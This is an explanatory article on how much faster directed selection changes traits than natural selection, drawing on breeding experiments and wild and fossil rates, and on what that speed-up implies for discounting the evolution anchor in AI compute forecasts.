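# How much faster directed selection changes traits than natural selection, and what this implies for evolution-based AI forecasts

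## What does the speed of selection have to do with forecasting AI?

Selection changes a population when some members leave more offspring than others and the offspring take after their parents. In natural selection, animals that survive and breed more successfully in their surroundings pass on more of their genes, whatever traits that happens to favour. In directed selection, which biologists also call artificial selection, people pick a trait, such as milk yield in cows, and breed the animals that show the most of it. The similar term "directional selection" refers to selection that pushes a trait one way, which can also happen in nature. Chance also changes populations, especially small ones, and "undirected evolution" is a convenient name for natural selection and chance together.

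Some forecasters of artificial intelligence use evolution as a yardstick. Evolution produced human intelligence, so the computation that animal brains did along the way gives a rough idea of how much computation it might take to produce a comparable intelligence in a machine. But evolution had no goal, and a search that aims at intelligence from the start ought to need less computation. The forecast depends on how much less. Breeding is one of the few cases where anyone can compare a directed search with an undirected one.

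### The evolution anchor

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication by a computer. Nobody had trained such a system in 2020, so Cotra used reference points from biology, which she called anchors. For each anchor, she estimated how much computation training would take with 2020 algorithms and assigned a probability that the anchor was the right guide.

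| Anchor | Median estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Human genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor | no estimate | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation one brain does between birth and age 32. The three neural-network anchors start from an artificial network somewhat more powerful than the human brain, and they differ in the "horizon", the amount of experience a network needs before it is possible to tell whether a change improved it. The genome anchor gives the network only as many adjustable numbers as human DNA has bytes. The evolution anchor, which requires the most computation of the six, counts all the computation animal brains did from the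 first neurons to modern humans.

Cotra reached it by multiplying three rough numbers:

$$10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \times 10^{21}\ \text{animals} \times 10^{4}\ \text{FLOP per second per animal} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The first number is the time since neurons appeared. Nearly all animals have neurons, so Cotra dated the first nervous systems to when animals split from the rest of complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is closer to 2 × 10^16 seconds than 10^16, but a factor of two hardly matters in this estimate. The other two numbers describe nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms. Estimates of how many are alive at any time range from 10^20 to 10^22. The best-studied species has about 7,500 connections between its neurons, from which Cotra estimated about 10,000 FLOP per second.

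Total computation helps explain the choice of a worm as the average ancestor. All living nematodes together perform about 10^25 FLOP per second. Seven billion humans, at 10^15 each, perform about 7 × 10^24, and for most of the past there were few humans or none. The anchor therefore mostly counts computation by very small nervous systems over a very long time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, compared the anchor with Google's 2022 language model PaLM, which took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The anchor is around 17 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) larger.

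Shulman and Bostrom made a similar estimate before Cotra, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), but counted insects instead of worms. They assumed 10^19 insects with 10^5 neurons each, as in a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to include all other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. Simulating one neuron takes anything from a few FLOP per second to more than 10^10, depending on how much of its chemistry the simulation includes. They concluded that a computer would need a speed of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second to replay a billion years of evolution in one year. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the total is roughly 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP, and Cotra's figure lies towards the lower end of that range.

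Both estimates leave out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects objections to Cotra's estimate, several of which concern this omission. Nuño Sempere estimated that simulating an environment would take about 10^30 FLOP, which is negligible next to Cotra's 10^41. Ege Erdil got 10^45 by dividing the energy the Earth has received from the Sun by the minimum energy per operation that physics permits. Simulating every molecule on Earth would take 10^60, though Shulman and Bostrom had already dismissed requiring that much detail as extreme pessimism. Ahuja and Schmidt redid the solar calculation using the efficiency of a human body instead of the physical limit and got 2 × 10^40, a little below Cotra's figure. It is mildly reassuring that two such different methods give similar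 results, but the solar figure depends heavily on the assumed efficiency.

Ahuja and Schmidt call the anchor a "soft upper bound" on the computation people should need, and Cotra's probabilities are consistent with this. She thought it about 90% likely that training would take no more computation than the evolution anchor predicts. She put the remaining 10% on a requirement above every anchor, and assumed that in that case nobody would build transformative AI this century. The anchor therefore affects the late end of her forecast much more than its middle. Karnofsky relied on that late end in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about two in three, partly because Cotra projected that people could by then afford as many computations as all animals in history have done.

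Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concedes that Cotra's central date, in the 2050s, no longer looks plausible. Her range of estimates for training compute has held up better. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, still takes its range from her report, with an upper end of 10^41 FLOP.

### Taking something off the anchor

Shulman and Bostrom thought their own range was too high, for a reason that also applies to Cotra's figure: most selection in nature acted on traits other than intelligence. They expected that engineers running an artificial evolution could avoid this and reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude. The reduction "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude", and they knew of no basis for choosing among these. In 2014, *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of notes for an online discussion of Bostrom's next book, still suggested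 a research project to find out how powerful evolution is at producing things like human-level intelligence.

The number of orders of magnitude that come off the evolution anchor, because a directed search would be cheaper than evolution was, is the discount. If a directed search needs F operations, then

$$\text{discount} = 41 - \log_{10} F$$

A discount of 5 orders of magnitude reduces Cotra's 10^41 FLOP to 10^36, and a discount of 10 reduces it to 10^31. A discount of 25 leaves 10^16 FLOP, which a human brain performs in about ten seconds by Cotra's estimate. So 25 cannot be right for her figure, and only makes sense when applied to the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range, which assumes a simulation that models each neuron in great detail.

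Even modest discounts change the anchor's role in the forecast. With a discount of 3 orders of magnitude, it coincides with the long-horizon neural network in the table. With a discount of 10, it requires the same compute as the short-horizon network and is no longer an upper bound. Cotra knew of ways to improve on evolution, such as using smaller populations, but she left the median discount at zero and expressed her doubts through a long tail of possibilities that require less compute.

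Measured speeds of selection offer a basis of the kind Shulman and Bostrom lacked. Suppose that directed selection moves a trait *k* times as far in each generation as undirected evolution does. It then needs only 1/*k* as many generations to cover the same distance. If every generation costs the same amount of computation, the total falls by a factor of *k* as well, so

$$\text{discount from speed} = \log_{10} k$$

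A hundredfold speed-up gives a discount of 2 orders of magnitude, and a ten-thousandfold speed-up gives 4. A discount of 10 from speed alone would require traits to change ten billion times faster under directed selection than in nature.

Speed should be measured per generation here, because the anchor counts operations rather than calendar time. Faster computers finish a search sooner but don't reduce the number of operations it takes. A search needs fewer operations only if each round of breeding and testing achieves more or uses less computation.

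The formula also rests on assumptions that may be wrong. It assumes that directed selection would keep its faster rate all the way from something like a worm to something like a person, although people have observed it over only a small fraction of that distance. It also assumes that the trait whose rate of change people have measured, often body size, is a fair stand-in for intelligence.

### Measuring selection

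Selection can act only on traits that vary. The heights of adults in a town, for example, roughly follow a bell curve, with most people near the average and a few far from it. The standard deviation measures the width of the curve, and about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.

Suppose that the people who become parents are, on average, taller than the town as a whole, counting each parent once for every child. The difference between the two averages is the selection differential, *S*. Dividing *S* by the standard deviation gives the selection intensity, *i*. Because *i* has no units, it allows comparisons between traits as different as height and litter size.

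Children do not usually inherit the whole gap. Some tall parents owe their height to good food in childhood, and others to lucky combinations of genes that break up when the genes shuffle between generations. Heritability, written *h*², is the share of the variation in a trait that parents pass on in the way that selection can use. If it is 1, the children average as far above the old mean as their parents did. If it is 0, they fall all the way back. The breeder's equation puts these pieces together:

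$$R = h^2 S$$

*R*, the response, is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. Dividing both sides by the standard deviation gives the response in standard deviations, which equals *h*² times *i*.

*Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process* (Gingerich, 2001) includes a worked example on human height. Gingerich had noticed that his students were on average about a centimetre taller than his own generation, and he asked how much selection would produce that difference. He set the older generation's average at 170.7 cm, with a standard deviation of about 5% of that, and assumed a heritability of 0.5. Under these assumptions, a selection intensity of 0.2 is enough. Parents who average 0.2 standard deviations above their generation, or about 172.4 cm, have children who average 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 standard deviations above it, or about 171.6 cm.

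Gingerich did not claim that selection had made his students taller. Better nutrition could explain the whole increase, and he knew of no evidence that the trend was heritable. The same caution applies to any trait measured over time, because the breeder's equation describes genetic change, which cannot be separated from the effects of diet by measuring the trait alone.

In his example, the chance of having children rises in a straight line with height, as it might under mild natural selection. That chance cannot fall below zero for the shortest people, which limits how steep the line can be. Gingerich found that with a heritability of 0.5, the trait can change by at most about 0.124 standard deviations per generation. A breeder can instead use truncation selection, which means breeding only from individuals above a cut-off. If the trait follows a bell curve and she breeds from the top fifth,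 the selection intensity is 1.4. With the same heritability, the response is 0.7 standard deviations per generation, more than five times Gingerich's maximum. For a trait that varied as much as human height, that would be about 6 cm in one generation.

Most of the breeder's advantage in the equation comes from *i*. She can also raise heritability somewhat by rearing all her animals on the same feed and in the same conditions, so that more of the remaining differences between them are genetic. But heritability cannot exceed 1, so if it starts at 0.5, it can at most double.

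Comparing a breeder's results with changes in a wild population or in fossils requires a common unit of speed. In 1949 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane proposed the darwin, a change in size by a factor of *e* (about 2.72) per million years. He found that horses had evolved at about 0.04 darwins. He also remarked that the generation is a more suitable unit of time if evolution depends on selection, and that the standard deviation is of some interest as a unit of change because variation is the raw material of evolution. Gingerich used those remarks to define a second unit, the haldane, which is a change of one standard deviation per generation.

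$$H = \frac{\bar{y}_2 - \bar{y}_1}{s_p \, I}$$

Here the two *ȳ* terms are the averages of the earlier and later samples, after taking the natural logarithm of every measurement. *I* is the number of generations between the samples, and *s*ₚ is their pooled standard deviation, which combines the spread of both and gives more weight to the larger:

$$s_p^2 = \frac{(n_1-1)s_1^2 + (n_2-1)s_2^2}{n_1+n_2-2}$$

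with *n* for the number of individuals in each sample and *s* for its standard deviation. The logarithms turn absolute differences into proportional ones. An extra gram is a large change in a mouse and nothing in an elephant, and the formula ought to reflect that.

For Gingerich's height example, the logged averages are 5.140 and 5.145, the standard deviation is 0.05 and the interval is one generation, so the rate is 0.005 / 0.05 = 0.1 haldanes. Had the same change taken ten generations, the rate would be 0.01. A population that kept up 0.1 haldanes for ten generations would shift by one standard deviation, which would put its average member above about 84% of the original population. Over a single generation, the rate in haldanes is *h*² times *i*, so the breeder's equation predicts it directly. Over longer periods the comparison needs care, because rates measured over different intervals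 are not directly comparable, and Gingerich reports the interval with every rate.

### Two meanings of "complex trait"

Intelligence is a complex trait, but the phrase has two meanings, and the speed of selection bears on them differently.

When geneticists discuss how fast selection changes a trait, they usually mean a polygenic trait, one that many genes each influence slightly. Height is the standard example. Every population already contains a range of heights, recombination produces more variation each generation, and selection can gradually move the average up or down. The breeder's equation suits such traits, and the haldane is a sensible unit for their rate of change. There is plentiful evidence from breeders' records, laboratory lines under selection for many generations, repeated measurements of wild animals, and fossils.

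The phrase can also mean a multi-part function, an ability that needs several parts to work together. To see, an animal needs cells that respond to light, some way of forming an image and nerves that use the signal. If no animal in a population has light-sensitive cells, none sees better than another, so the selection differential for eyesight and the response are both zero, however strict the breeder is. She has to wait for mutations to supply the parts. A rate in haldanes has no meaning for an ability that is absent at the start, and a thousandfold speed-up in body size would be very weak evidence about the speed-up for a first eye. The useful measure is the number of generations or attempts before the ability appears, and the evidence has to come from cases where something new arose, for instance in microbes or in evolving computer programs.

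Animals of one species differ by degrees in brain size and in how quickly they learn, and selection can act on those differences as it acts on height. It is much less clear whether evolution got from a worm's nerves to a human brain entirely through such differences. Shulman and Bostrom describe two extreme possibilities. In Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level minds, and most planets with life end up with something comparable. In Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare, no smooth path connects them, and evolution reaches one only by extraordinary luck.

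If the path to intelligence is smooth, each stretch of it resembles a polygenic trait, and rates from breeding experiments plausibly carry over. If intelligence is hard to evolve, those rates apply only to the stretches between lucky finds, and directing selection does little to speed up the finds themselves. The fact that humans evolved can't tell us which case is right, because any species able to ask the question will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet, however many planets it failed on. Shulman and Bostrom thought that the record of evolution on Earth ruled out many versions of the hard case, but not all of them. If Earth was one of the rare successes, the anchor of 10^41 FLOP covers only a successful run, and an estimate for rerunning evolution would have to include the failed runs too. Erdil's version of this objection, which Ahuja and Schmidt collected with others, raises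 the anchor by up to 6 orders of magnitude, enough to cancel a millionfold speed-up.

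## How fast do traits change when people choose the parents?

Polygenic traits such as body size give the clearest measurements of how fast directed selection works. *Replicated selection for body weight in mice* (Falconer, 1973) reports one of the easiest experiments to interpret, because Falconer ran it six times in parallel. A line bred from a few pairs of animals changes by chance as well as in response to selection, and an experimenter with only one line cannot separate the two effects.

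### Mice

The founding mice came from a strain of mixed ancestry, including older lines selected for large or small size, so they carried plenty of variation. In 1964, after about 15 generations of random mating, Falconer set up six groups and split each into three lines. He weighed the mice at six weeks. For the "large" line he bred from the heaviest mice in each litter, for the "small" line from the lightest, and for the control line he ignored weight. Every line had eight breeding pairs per generation.

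After 23 generations, the large mice weighed about 45% more than the controls and the small mice about 38% less, so the large mice were on average 2.3 times as heavy as the small ones. The controls showed no trend. Gingerich calculated mean rates of 0.111 haldanes (standard deviations per generation) for the large lines, −0.137 for the small lines and 0.012 for the controls. Over the whole experiment, these rates add up to an increase of about 2.6 standard deviations in the large lines and a decrease of about 3.2 in the small lines.

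Single-generation rates varied widely around the average. Six lines over 23 generations give 138 such rates in each direction, and those for the large lines had a standard deviation of 0.385, more than three times their mean. If the rates follow a bell curve, lines selected for large size got lighter in nearly four generations out of ten. One of the six groups showed almost no downward response for ten generations but later caught up. Falconer warned that a single experiment of this size can be very misleading about the rate, even after ten generations.

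A rate of 0.11 is also slow compared with the 0.7 in the earlier example of a breeder who keeps the top fifth. The main reason is that he took two mice from every litter, to limit inbreeding and preserve genetic variation, and so ignored the differences between litters, which made up about half of the variation in weight. Each line had an effective population size of 32, although only 16 mice bred in each generation. Effective population size is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variation by chance as fast as the real one does.

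For ten generations the response was nearly linear. Then the large lines slowed, and all six seemed to be heading for the same selection limit, the point at which a line stops responding, at an average of about 34 grams. The small lines showed no sign of a limit, but their mice came to differ so little in weight that there was not much left to select.

### Flies and maize

Fruit flies breed in two weeks, so longer experiments are practical. In *Long-term selection for a quantitative character in large replicate populations of Drosophila*, Yoo (1980) bred six lines for more bristles on the abdomen over 86 to 89 generations. The top 20% of flies became the parents, with 50 pairs per line. The lines kept responding for at least 75 generations. Their average total gain was more than 36 additive genetic standard deviations, a unit based only on the variation that parents reliably pass on.

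The gain looks larger in that unit than it would in haldanes, because one additive genetic standard deviation equals an ordinary one multiplied by the square root of the heritability. *Artificial selection with differing population structures* gives a heritability of 0.20 for what appears to be the same stock, so 36 of these units are about 16 ordinary standard deviations, or roughly 0.18 per generation. *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* (Pagel, Gardner and Meade, 2025) gives a range of 13 to 19 standard deviations over 75 to 90 generations, or 0.18 to 0.22 per generation.

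The total was also 51 times the gain in the first generation. That first gain works out to about 0.32 standard deviations, close to the 0.28 that the breeder's equation predicts for a heritability of 0.2 and a selection intensity of 1.4. If the lines had kept improving at that rate, they would have gained nearly 90 times as much as in the first generation, so their average gain per generation was a little under 60% of the first. When selection ended, most of the lines were unstable and quickly lost much of what they had gained.

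These rates use standard deviations on the ordinary scale, whereas Gingerich defines the haldane using logarithms, and the difference matters when a trait changes this much. The founding flies averaged about 8 bristles with a standard deviation of 1.6, so a rise of 16 standard deviations would take them to about 33. On a log scale, that fourfold rise is only about 7 of the founders' standard deviations, a rate of 0.08 haldanes, so the choice of scale changes the rate by a factor of about two.

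The most impressive result is for flight speed in fruit flies, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Weber (1996), in *Large Genetic Change at Small Fitness Cost in Large Populations of Drosophila*, put flies in a wind tunnel with a light at the upwind end and bred from the 4.5% that got furthest against the wind. He did this in two populations with effective sizes between 500 and 1,000. In 100 generations, their average "apparent flying speed", which he inferred from how far upwind they ended up, rose from about 2 to 170 cm per second. It was still rising by then, but more slowly, and the selected flies competed about as well as the controls.

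Other measurements of the same lines showed a much smaller change in flying ability. *Aerial performance of Drosophila melanogaster from populations selected for upwind flight ability* (Marden, Wolf and Weber, 1997) tracked flies in still air after 160 generations of selection. Selected and control flies had nearly the same top speed, about 85 cm per second, but the selected flies reached it much more often. *Selection for increased flight performance in Drosophila melanogaster* (Walker, Simons and Weber) tested short bursts of flight and found that the selected flies could make headway against winds 37 to 40% stronger than the controls could. The selected flies were also 32% heavier. Selection had probably favoured flies that were drawn to light and less inclined to crouch when the wind blew, both of which help in the tunnel.

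Even the 37 to 40% depended on the choice of controls. After about 520 generations of selection, Wheeler (2013), in *Flying Speed in Drosophila melanogaster Selected for Fast Flight*, compared the selected lines with flies descended from recent wild catches. The old control lines had become slower during some 20 years in confinement, where flying well brought little advantage. The selected flies reached average top speeds of 170 to 177 cm per second, against 120 to 136 for the nearly wild flies. The selected males were about 30% faster and the females about 45% faster, which Wheeler thought the selected flies' greater weight could probably explain. An 85-fold gain in tunnel score therefore corresponded to a gain of less than 50% in flying speed, so a rate calculated from the scores would not show how fast flight evolved.

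The longest experiment is on maize, which C. G. Hopkins began selecting at the University of Illinois in 1896 for the oil and protein content of its kernels, with a high and a low line for each. The original variety contained about 4.7% oil. Leng and Woodworth reported in *Illinois chemical strains* that after 50 generations, in the 1949 harvest, the high-oil line contained 15.36% oil and the low-oil line 1.01%, while the high-protein line contained 19.45% protein and the low-protein line 4.91%. By the early 2000s the high-oil line had reached about 22% oil. Pagel and colleagues put the total change in oil and other traits at 8 to 27 standard deviations over 70 generations, or 0.11 to 0.39 per generation.

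*From Means to QTL* (Dudley 2007) extends the record to 2005, when the high-oil line had been through 106 generations of selection and the high-protein line 105. Neither had reached a limit, but both low lines had. The reason is fairly clear for oil, since a line at 1% can hardly fall further. A stall in a high line can be temporary, however. Around generation 50, the high-protein line had changed little for years, and an observer could easily have mistaken that for its limit.

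### The farm foxes

Behaviour also responds to selection. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness near Novosibirsk. He started with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. His staff scored how each pup reacted when a person offered it food and tried to touch it, and they bred from about 5% of the males and 20% of the females. Lyudmila Trut, who took over the experiment, reported in 1999 that "elite" pups, which sought out people and licked them as dogs do, made up 18% of the tenth generation and 35% of the twentieth. By the late 1990s they made up 70 to 80%.

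If tameness follows a bell curve and every pup above a fixed cut-off counts as elite, the rise from 18% to 35% elite pups means that average tameness increased by about half a standard deviation in ten generations, or 0.05 standard deviations per generation. Elite pups were almost absent at first, so the early rate must have been higher. This estimate is crude, since nobody knows whether the cut-off stayed the same over the years.

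Researchers dispute how much of the foxes' tameness came from the experiment. Trut acknowledged that the founders were already tamer than wild foxes after decades on fur farms. In 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues traced the stock to farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century and some of the animals were already friendly. They mainly challenged the popular claim that selecting for tameness alone had also produced spotted coats and floppy ears. They did not dispute that the foxes became tamer under selection, and Belyaev's group also kept unselected foxes for comparison. But variants that favour tameness may already have been common in the founders, in which case foxes caught in the wild would have responded more slowly.

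### What is typical

Gingerich (2019), in *Phenotypic Change in Experimental Lineages*, pooled 14 selection experiments from eight published studies. The data archive, *Data from: Rates of evolution* (2019), covers maize, two species of fruit fly, chickens and mice. He drew 672 "step rates" from it, each measuring the change from one generation to the next, with a median of 0.33 haldanes. The median was almost the same for selection toward higher values (0.32) as for selection toward lower values (0.35).

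The median step rate of 0.33 for selected lines overstates how fast they change over many generations. A step rate measures how far the average moved in one generation, in either direction, so it includes chance, differences in feed and measurement error. The unselected control lines had a median step rate of 0.23 even though they showed no net change. For the large mice, with a mean of 0.111 and a standard deviation of 0.385, a bell curve would give a typical step size of about 0.27, more than twice the net rate. Gingerich found that selected lines differ from controls mainly because their steps tend to go in the same direction. Comparisons with nature should use the net rate over many generations.

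| Experiment | Generations | Total change | Net rate (standard deviations per generation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice, large lines | 23 | +45% in weight, about 2.6 standard deviations | 0.11 |
| Mice, small lines | 23 | −38% in weight, about 3.2 standard deviations | 0.14 |
| Mice, controls | 23 | no trend | 0.01 |
| Fruit fly bristles | 75–90 | 13–19 standard deviations | 0.18–0.22 |
| Maize oil and other traits | 70 | 8–27 standard deviations | 0.11–0.39 |
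| Fox tameness | 10 (10th to 20th) | elite pups from 18% to 35% | about 0.05 |
| Fruit fly flight | about 520 | 30–45% faster than nearly wild flies | not known |

Most of these rates fall between 0.1 and 0.4. Strict selection in flies and maize changed traits only about two or three times as fast per generation as the gentle selection in mice, though it went on for much longer.

### How breeders reach these rates

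Much of the speed of directed selection comes from keeping a constant target. Gingerich simulated populations that all changed by 0.1 standard deviations in every generation and differed only in direction. After 100 generations, a population that always moves the same way is 10 standard deviations from its starting point. If chance decides the direction each time, the typical distance is about 1 standard deviation, and if the direction reverses in every generation, the population never gets more than 0.1 away. A breeder who keeps the same goal for a century moves the population steadily in one direction, as in the first case.

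Strict culling also speeds up change. According to Pagel and colleagues, long-term selection experiments typically remove 80 to 95% of each generation. Breeding from the top 5% instead of the top 20% raises the selection intensity from 1.4 to about 2.1. Using a quarter as many parents therefore makes the trait change only about 50% faster, as long as heritability stays the same.

The culled population then has to grow back to its original size, or it will soon die out. If a breeder removes 80% of the animals, each remaining pair must leave ten offspring that live long enough for her to measure. If she removes 95%, each pair must leave forty. Flies and maize plants can do this easily. Falconer's mice could not have, and he kept two out of perhaps six to ten in each litter.

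Breeders also protect their animals from most of what would kill them in the wild. The mice had regular food, and before selection began Falconer improved their diet and removed their mites. From generation 10 onwards, some lines occasionally fell to two or three breeding pairs because matings failed, and he rescued them with extra matings and second litters. By the end of the experiment, the lines selected for small size were about half as productive as the controls, counting fertility, litter size and survival to weaning. In the wild, lines like these might well have died out, and natural selection would have opposed the change in size long before then.

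### Old variation and new mutations

Selection can act on standing variation, the genetic differences already present when it begins, or on mutations that arise along the way. Short experiments rely almost entirely on standing variation. Pagel and colleagues report that each generation of mutation commonly adds 0.01% to 1% as much variance to a trait as the environment contributes. If genes and environment contribute equally at the start, ten generations of mutation add at most a tenth of the original genetic variance, and usually far less. Over 100 generations, mutation could add between 1% and 100% of the original genetic variance, so the long experiments may have depended substantially on it.

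Selection on standing variation can take a population well beyond its original range, because it brings together in one animal variants that were scattered among many. In *Selection for long and short sleep duration in Drosophila melanogaster*, two lines of fruit flies bred for short sleep ended up sleeping about 4.5 and 3 hours a day. That is comparable to flies with single mutations known to disrupt sleep, but the selected lines got there through naturally occurring gene variants. The change can also involve much of the genome. Lillie, Honaker and colleagues (2019) found, in *Supplemental Material for Lillie et al., 2019*, that Virginia chicken lines bred for high and low body weight differed strongly in 14.2% of their genome by generation 55, spread over 395 regions.

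The mice behaved as though they were using up a fixed stock of genetic variation. All six large lines approached the same limit. Falconer took this as a sign that a few genes with large effects were responsible, since many genes with small effects would have left the lines at different levels. Yoo's fly lines were less predictable. In most of them, the trait began changing faster at least once in later generations. A new mutation of large effect would cause this, but so could a rare reshuffling of old variants.

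The maize experiment probably produced a new mutation, though it affected a trait other than protein content. Plants in the low-protein line stay green unusually late in the season, and Stephen Moose's group at Illinois traced this to a broken copy of a gene called NAC7. Moose told Lab Manager, in *Yield-Boosting Stay-Green Gene Identified from 118-Year-Old Experiment in Corn*, that the mutation seemed to have happened during the experiment, but he could not be certain because the crop scientists had thrown out the original 1896 seed in the 1920s. According to the University of Illinois, the protein lines responded within about ten generations, which is too fast for new mutations to have been the main cause.

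The laboratory roundworm *C. elegans* mostly fertilises itself, so a standard strain has very little existing genetic variation and selection has to rely on new mutations. *Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes*, a review by Teotónio, Estes and colleagues (2017), describes experiments that selected such worms for larger and smaller bodies. The response depended on which mutations arose, and these made worms smaller more often than larger.

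This weakens any attempt to extend the early rates over the whole of evolution. The variation that breeders use up in their first few dozen generations had built up in the ancestors over a much longer time, under natural selection and chance. A directed search that went all the way from worm to human could not start each stage with such a store of variation, and its long-run speed would be limited by how fast mutation and recombination supplied more.

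## How fast do wild populations change, and how large is the gap?

Breeders have changed traits by roughly 0.1 to 0.4 standard deviations per generation for dozens of generations. Calculating the speed-up also requires a natural rate, the rate at which traits change when nobody chooses the parents. Biologists' estimates of natural rates from living populations, fossils and models range from about half a standard deviation per generation to a millionth of one, mostly because they measured over different lengths of time.

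### Populations alive today

In 1999 Andrew Hendry and Michael Kinnison compiled published rates of change in wild populations, and the compilation has grown since. *The pace of modern life II* (Kinnison and Hendry, 2001) had 2,151 rates in haldanes from 30 animal species, and *The pace of modern life, revisited* (Sanderson, Beausoleil and colleagues, 2022) had 7,338 estimates. *PROCEED v6.1* (Gorné, Hendry and colleagues, 2025) describes a database of 9,263 records from 428 species of animals and plants. Half of those records cover 45 years or less, and none covers more than 500. The database excludes artificial selection experiments, so it describes change without deliberate breeding.

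Many records of change in wild populations follow a sudden change in the surroundings, such as the opening of a mine or the arrival of a species in a new region, so they don't describe undisturbed nature. Biologists also have less reason to publish on a population that didn't change, so typical rates probably look higher than they are. Sanderson and colleagues found only a small absolute difference in the rate of change between populations that people had disturbed and those they had not. Harvesting, such as hunting and fishing, caused faster change than other disturbances. It is also the disturbance most like selective breeding, since hunters and fishers often take the largest animals year after year.

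Most natural rates of change are well below the rates breeders achieve. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) reports that rates above 0.1 haldanes (standard deviations per generation) are not uncommon in living populations, but most are lower. Pagel and colleagues reanalysed 31 populations from Hendry and Kinnison's 1999 article, with records spanning 1 to 111 generations. The median rate was 0.055 haldanes, and the middle half of the populations ranged from 0.024 to 0.382. For the 12 populations with records longer than 20 generations, the median was only 0.0185.

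Even these numbers may overstate how fast populations evolve, because bodies and behaviour also respond directly to the environment without genetic change, which biologists call phenotypic plasticity. Kopp and Matuszewski report that studies that control for the environment find lower rates. One way to control for it is to grow seeds collected in different years side by side. *A resurrection study reveals rapid adaptive evolution within populations* compared an invasive plant's 1994 and 2005 generations in this way and found rates of 0.011 to 0.126 haldanes, most of them between 0.038 and 0.078. The range covers only the traits that changed significantly, so an average over every trait would be lower.

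In birds, it can be hard to tell evolution from plasticity. Pagel and colleagues collected 37 populations, nearly all of them birds, that biologists had followed for a median of 29 years while the climate warmed. In 25 of them, seasonal events such as egg-laying moved earlier, at a median of 0.022 standard deviations per year, or 0.044 to 0.088 per generation if a generation takes two to four years. This median excludes the 12 populations that did not move earlier. Pagel and colleagues cite a review by Charmantier, who knew of no direct evidence that any bird population's seasonal timing had evolved in response to climate change. The genetic part of the change could therefore be much smaller than the measured trend, or zero.

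### Why rates fall as the interval grows

Fossils give far lower rates. In Gingerich's survey, fossil lineages changed at 10^-2 to 10^-6 haldanes over intervals of a hundred to a million generations, while historical records spanning ten to a hundred generations gave 10^-1 to 10^-2. In both groups, rates are lower over longer intervals, and multiplying each rate by its interval gives a total change of about one standard deviation. These are round numbers, but they imply that samples of a lineage taken a million generations apart typically differ about as much as samples taken fifty generations apart.

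This can happen if most changes cancel out. Gingerich's simulated populations all took steps of 0.1 standard deviations, but over 100 generations their net rates were 0.1 for steady change, about 0.01 for random change and at most 0.001 for change that reversed direction every time. Gingerich writes the general relationship as

$$R = r \, I^{-m} \quad\text{or}\quad \log R = \log r - m \log I$$

where *R* is the measured rate, *r* is the size of a single-generation step and *I* is the interval in generations. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall along a line with slope −*m*. Steady change has a slope of 0, because the distance grows in proportion to time. A random walk has a slope of −0.5, because its typical distance grows only with the square root of time. Back-and-forth change has a slope of −1, because the distance doesn't grow at all.

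| Data | Slope |
|---|---|
| Steady change (theory) | 0 |
| Random walk (theory) | −0.5 |
| Back-and-forth change (theory) | −1 |
| Falconer's small mice | −0.15 |
| Falconer's large mice | −0.24 |
| Falconer's unselected mice | −0.84 |
| Hendry and Kinnison's 1999 compilation | −1.05 |
| Wild mice in Michigan over a century | −1.20 |
| Fossil lineages | −1.02 |

The lines that Falconer selected changed almost steadily, while the unselected mice in the same laboratory, the wild populations and the fossils showed nearly back-and-forth change.

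Gingerich attributes the reversals in mammals to the narrow range of body sizes. The smallest living mammal, a shrew, weighs about 3 grams, and the largest, the blue whale, about 100 tonnes. Because body weight within a species has a standard deviation of about 15%, the two are only about 100 standard deviations apart. A lineage that steadily gained 0.1 standard deviations per generation could cross the whole range in about 1,000 generations, and the modern groups of mammals have had at least 10 million. Even lineages that changed size at random would have spread over the full range within about 65,000 generations, less than 1% of the time available. After that they could only move within it. Gingerich does not claim that every trait has such narrow limits.

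### How much of the fall is arithmetic?

A rate is a change *d* divided by a time *t*, and a graph of rate against interval therefore has time on both axes. Anyone who divides a set of unrelated numbers by *t* and plots the results against *t* will get a falling line. De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, make the point with logarithms. Since log(*d*/*t*) = log *d* − log *t*,

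$$\text{slope of rate against time} = \text{slope of change against time} - 1$$

If the amount of change doesn't depend on the interval, the first slope on the right is 0 and the rate falls with a slope of −1. The line is flat only if change builds up in proportion to time, and it rises only if change accelerates.

To test how much this matters, De Lisle and Svensson reanalysed six published datasets. The largest contains 5,392 records of vertebrate body size and has a slope of −1.02. Another covers 23 cases of recent evolution in sexually selected traits, such as colour and behaviour, over 3 to 26 generations, and has a slope of −1.31, with an uncertainty range that includes −1. The most telling dataset contains 302 changes within a single generation, mostly in long-lived, harvested fish. No evolution across generations can have occurred in that time, but the rates still fall as the interval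 lengthens, with a slope of −0.83.

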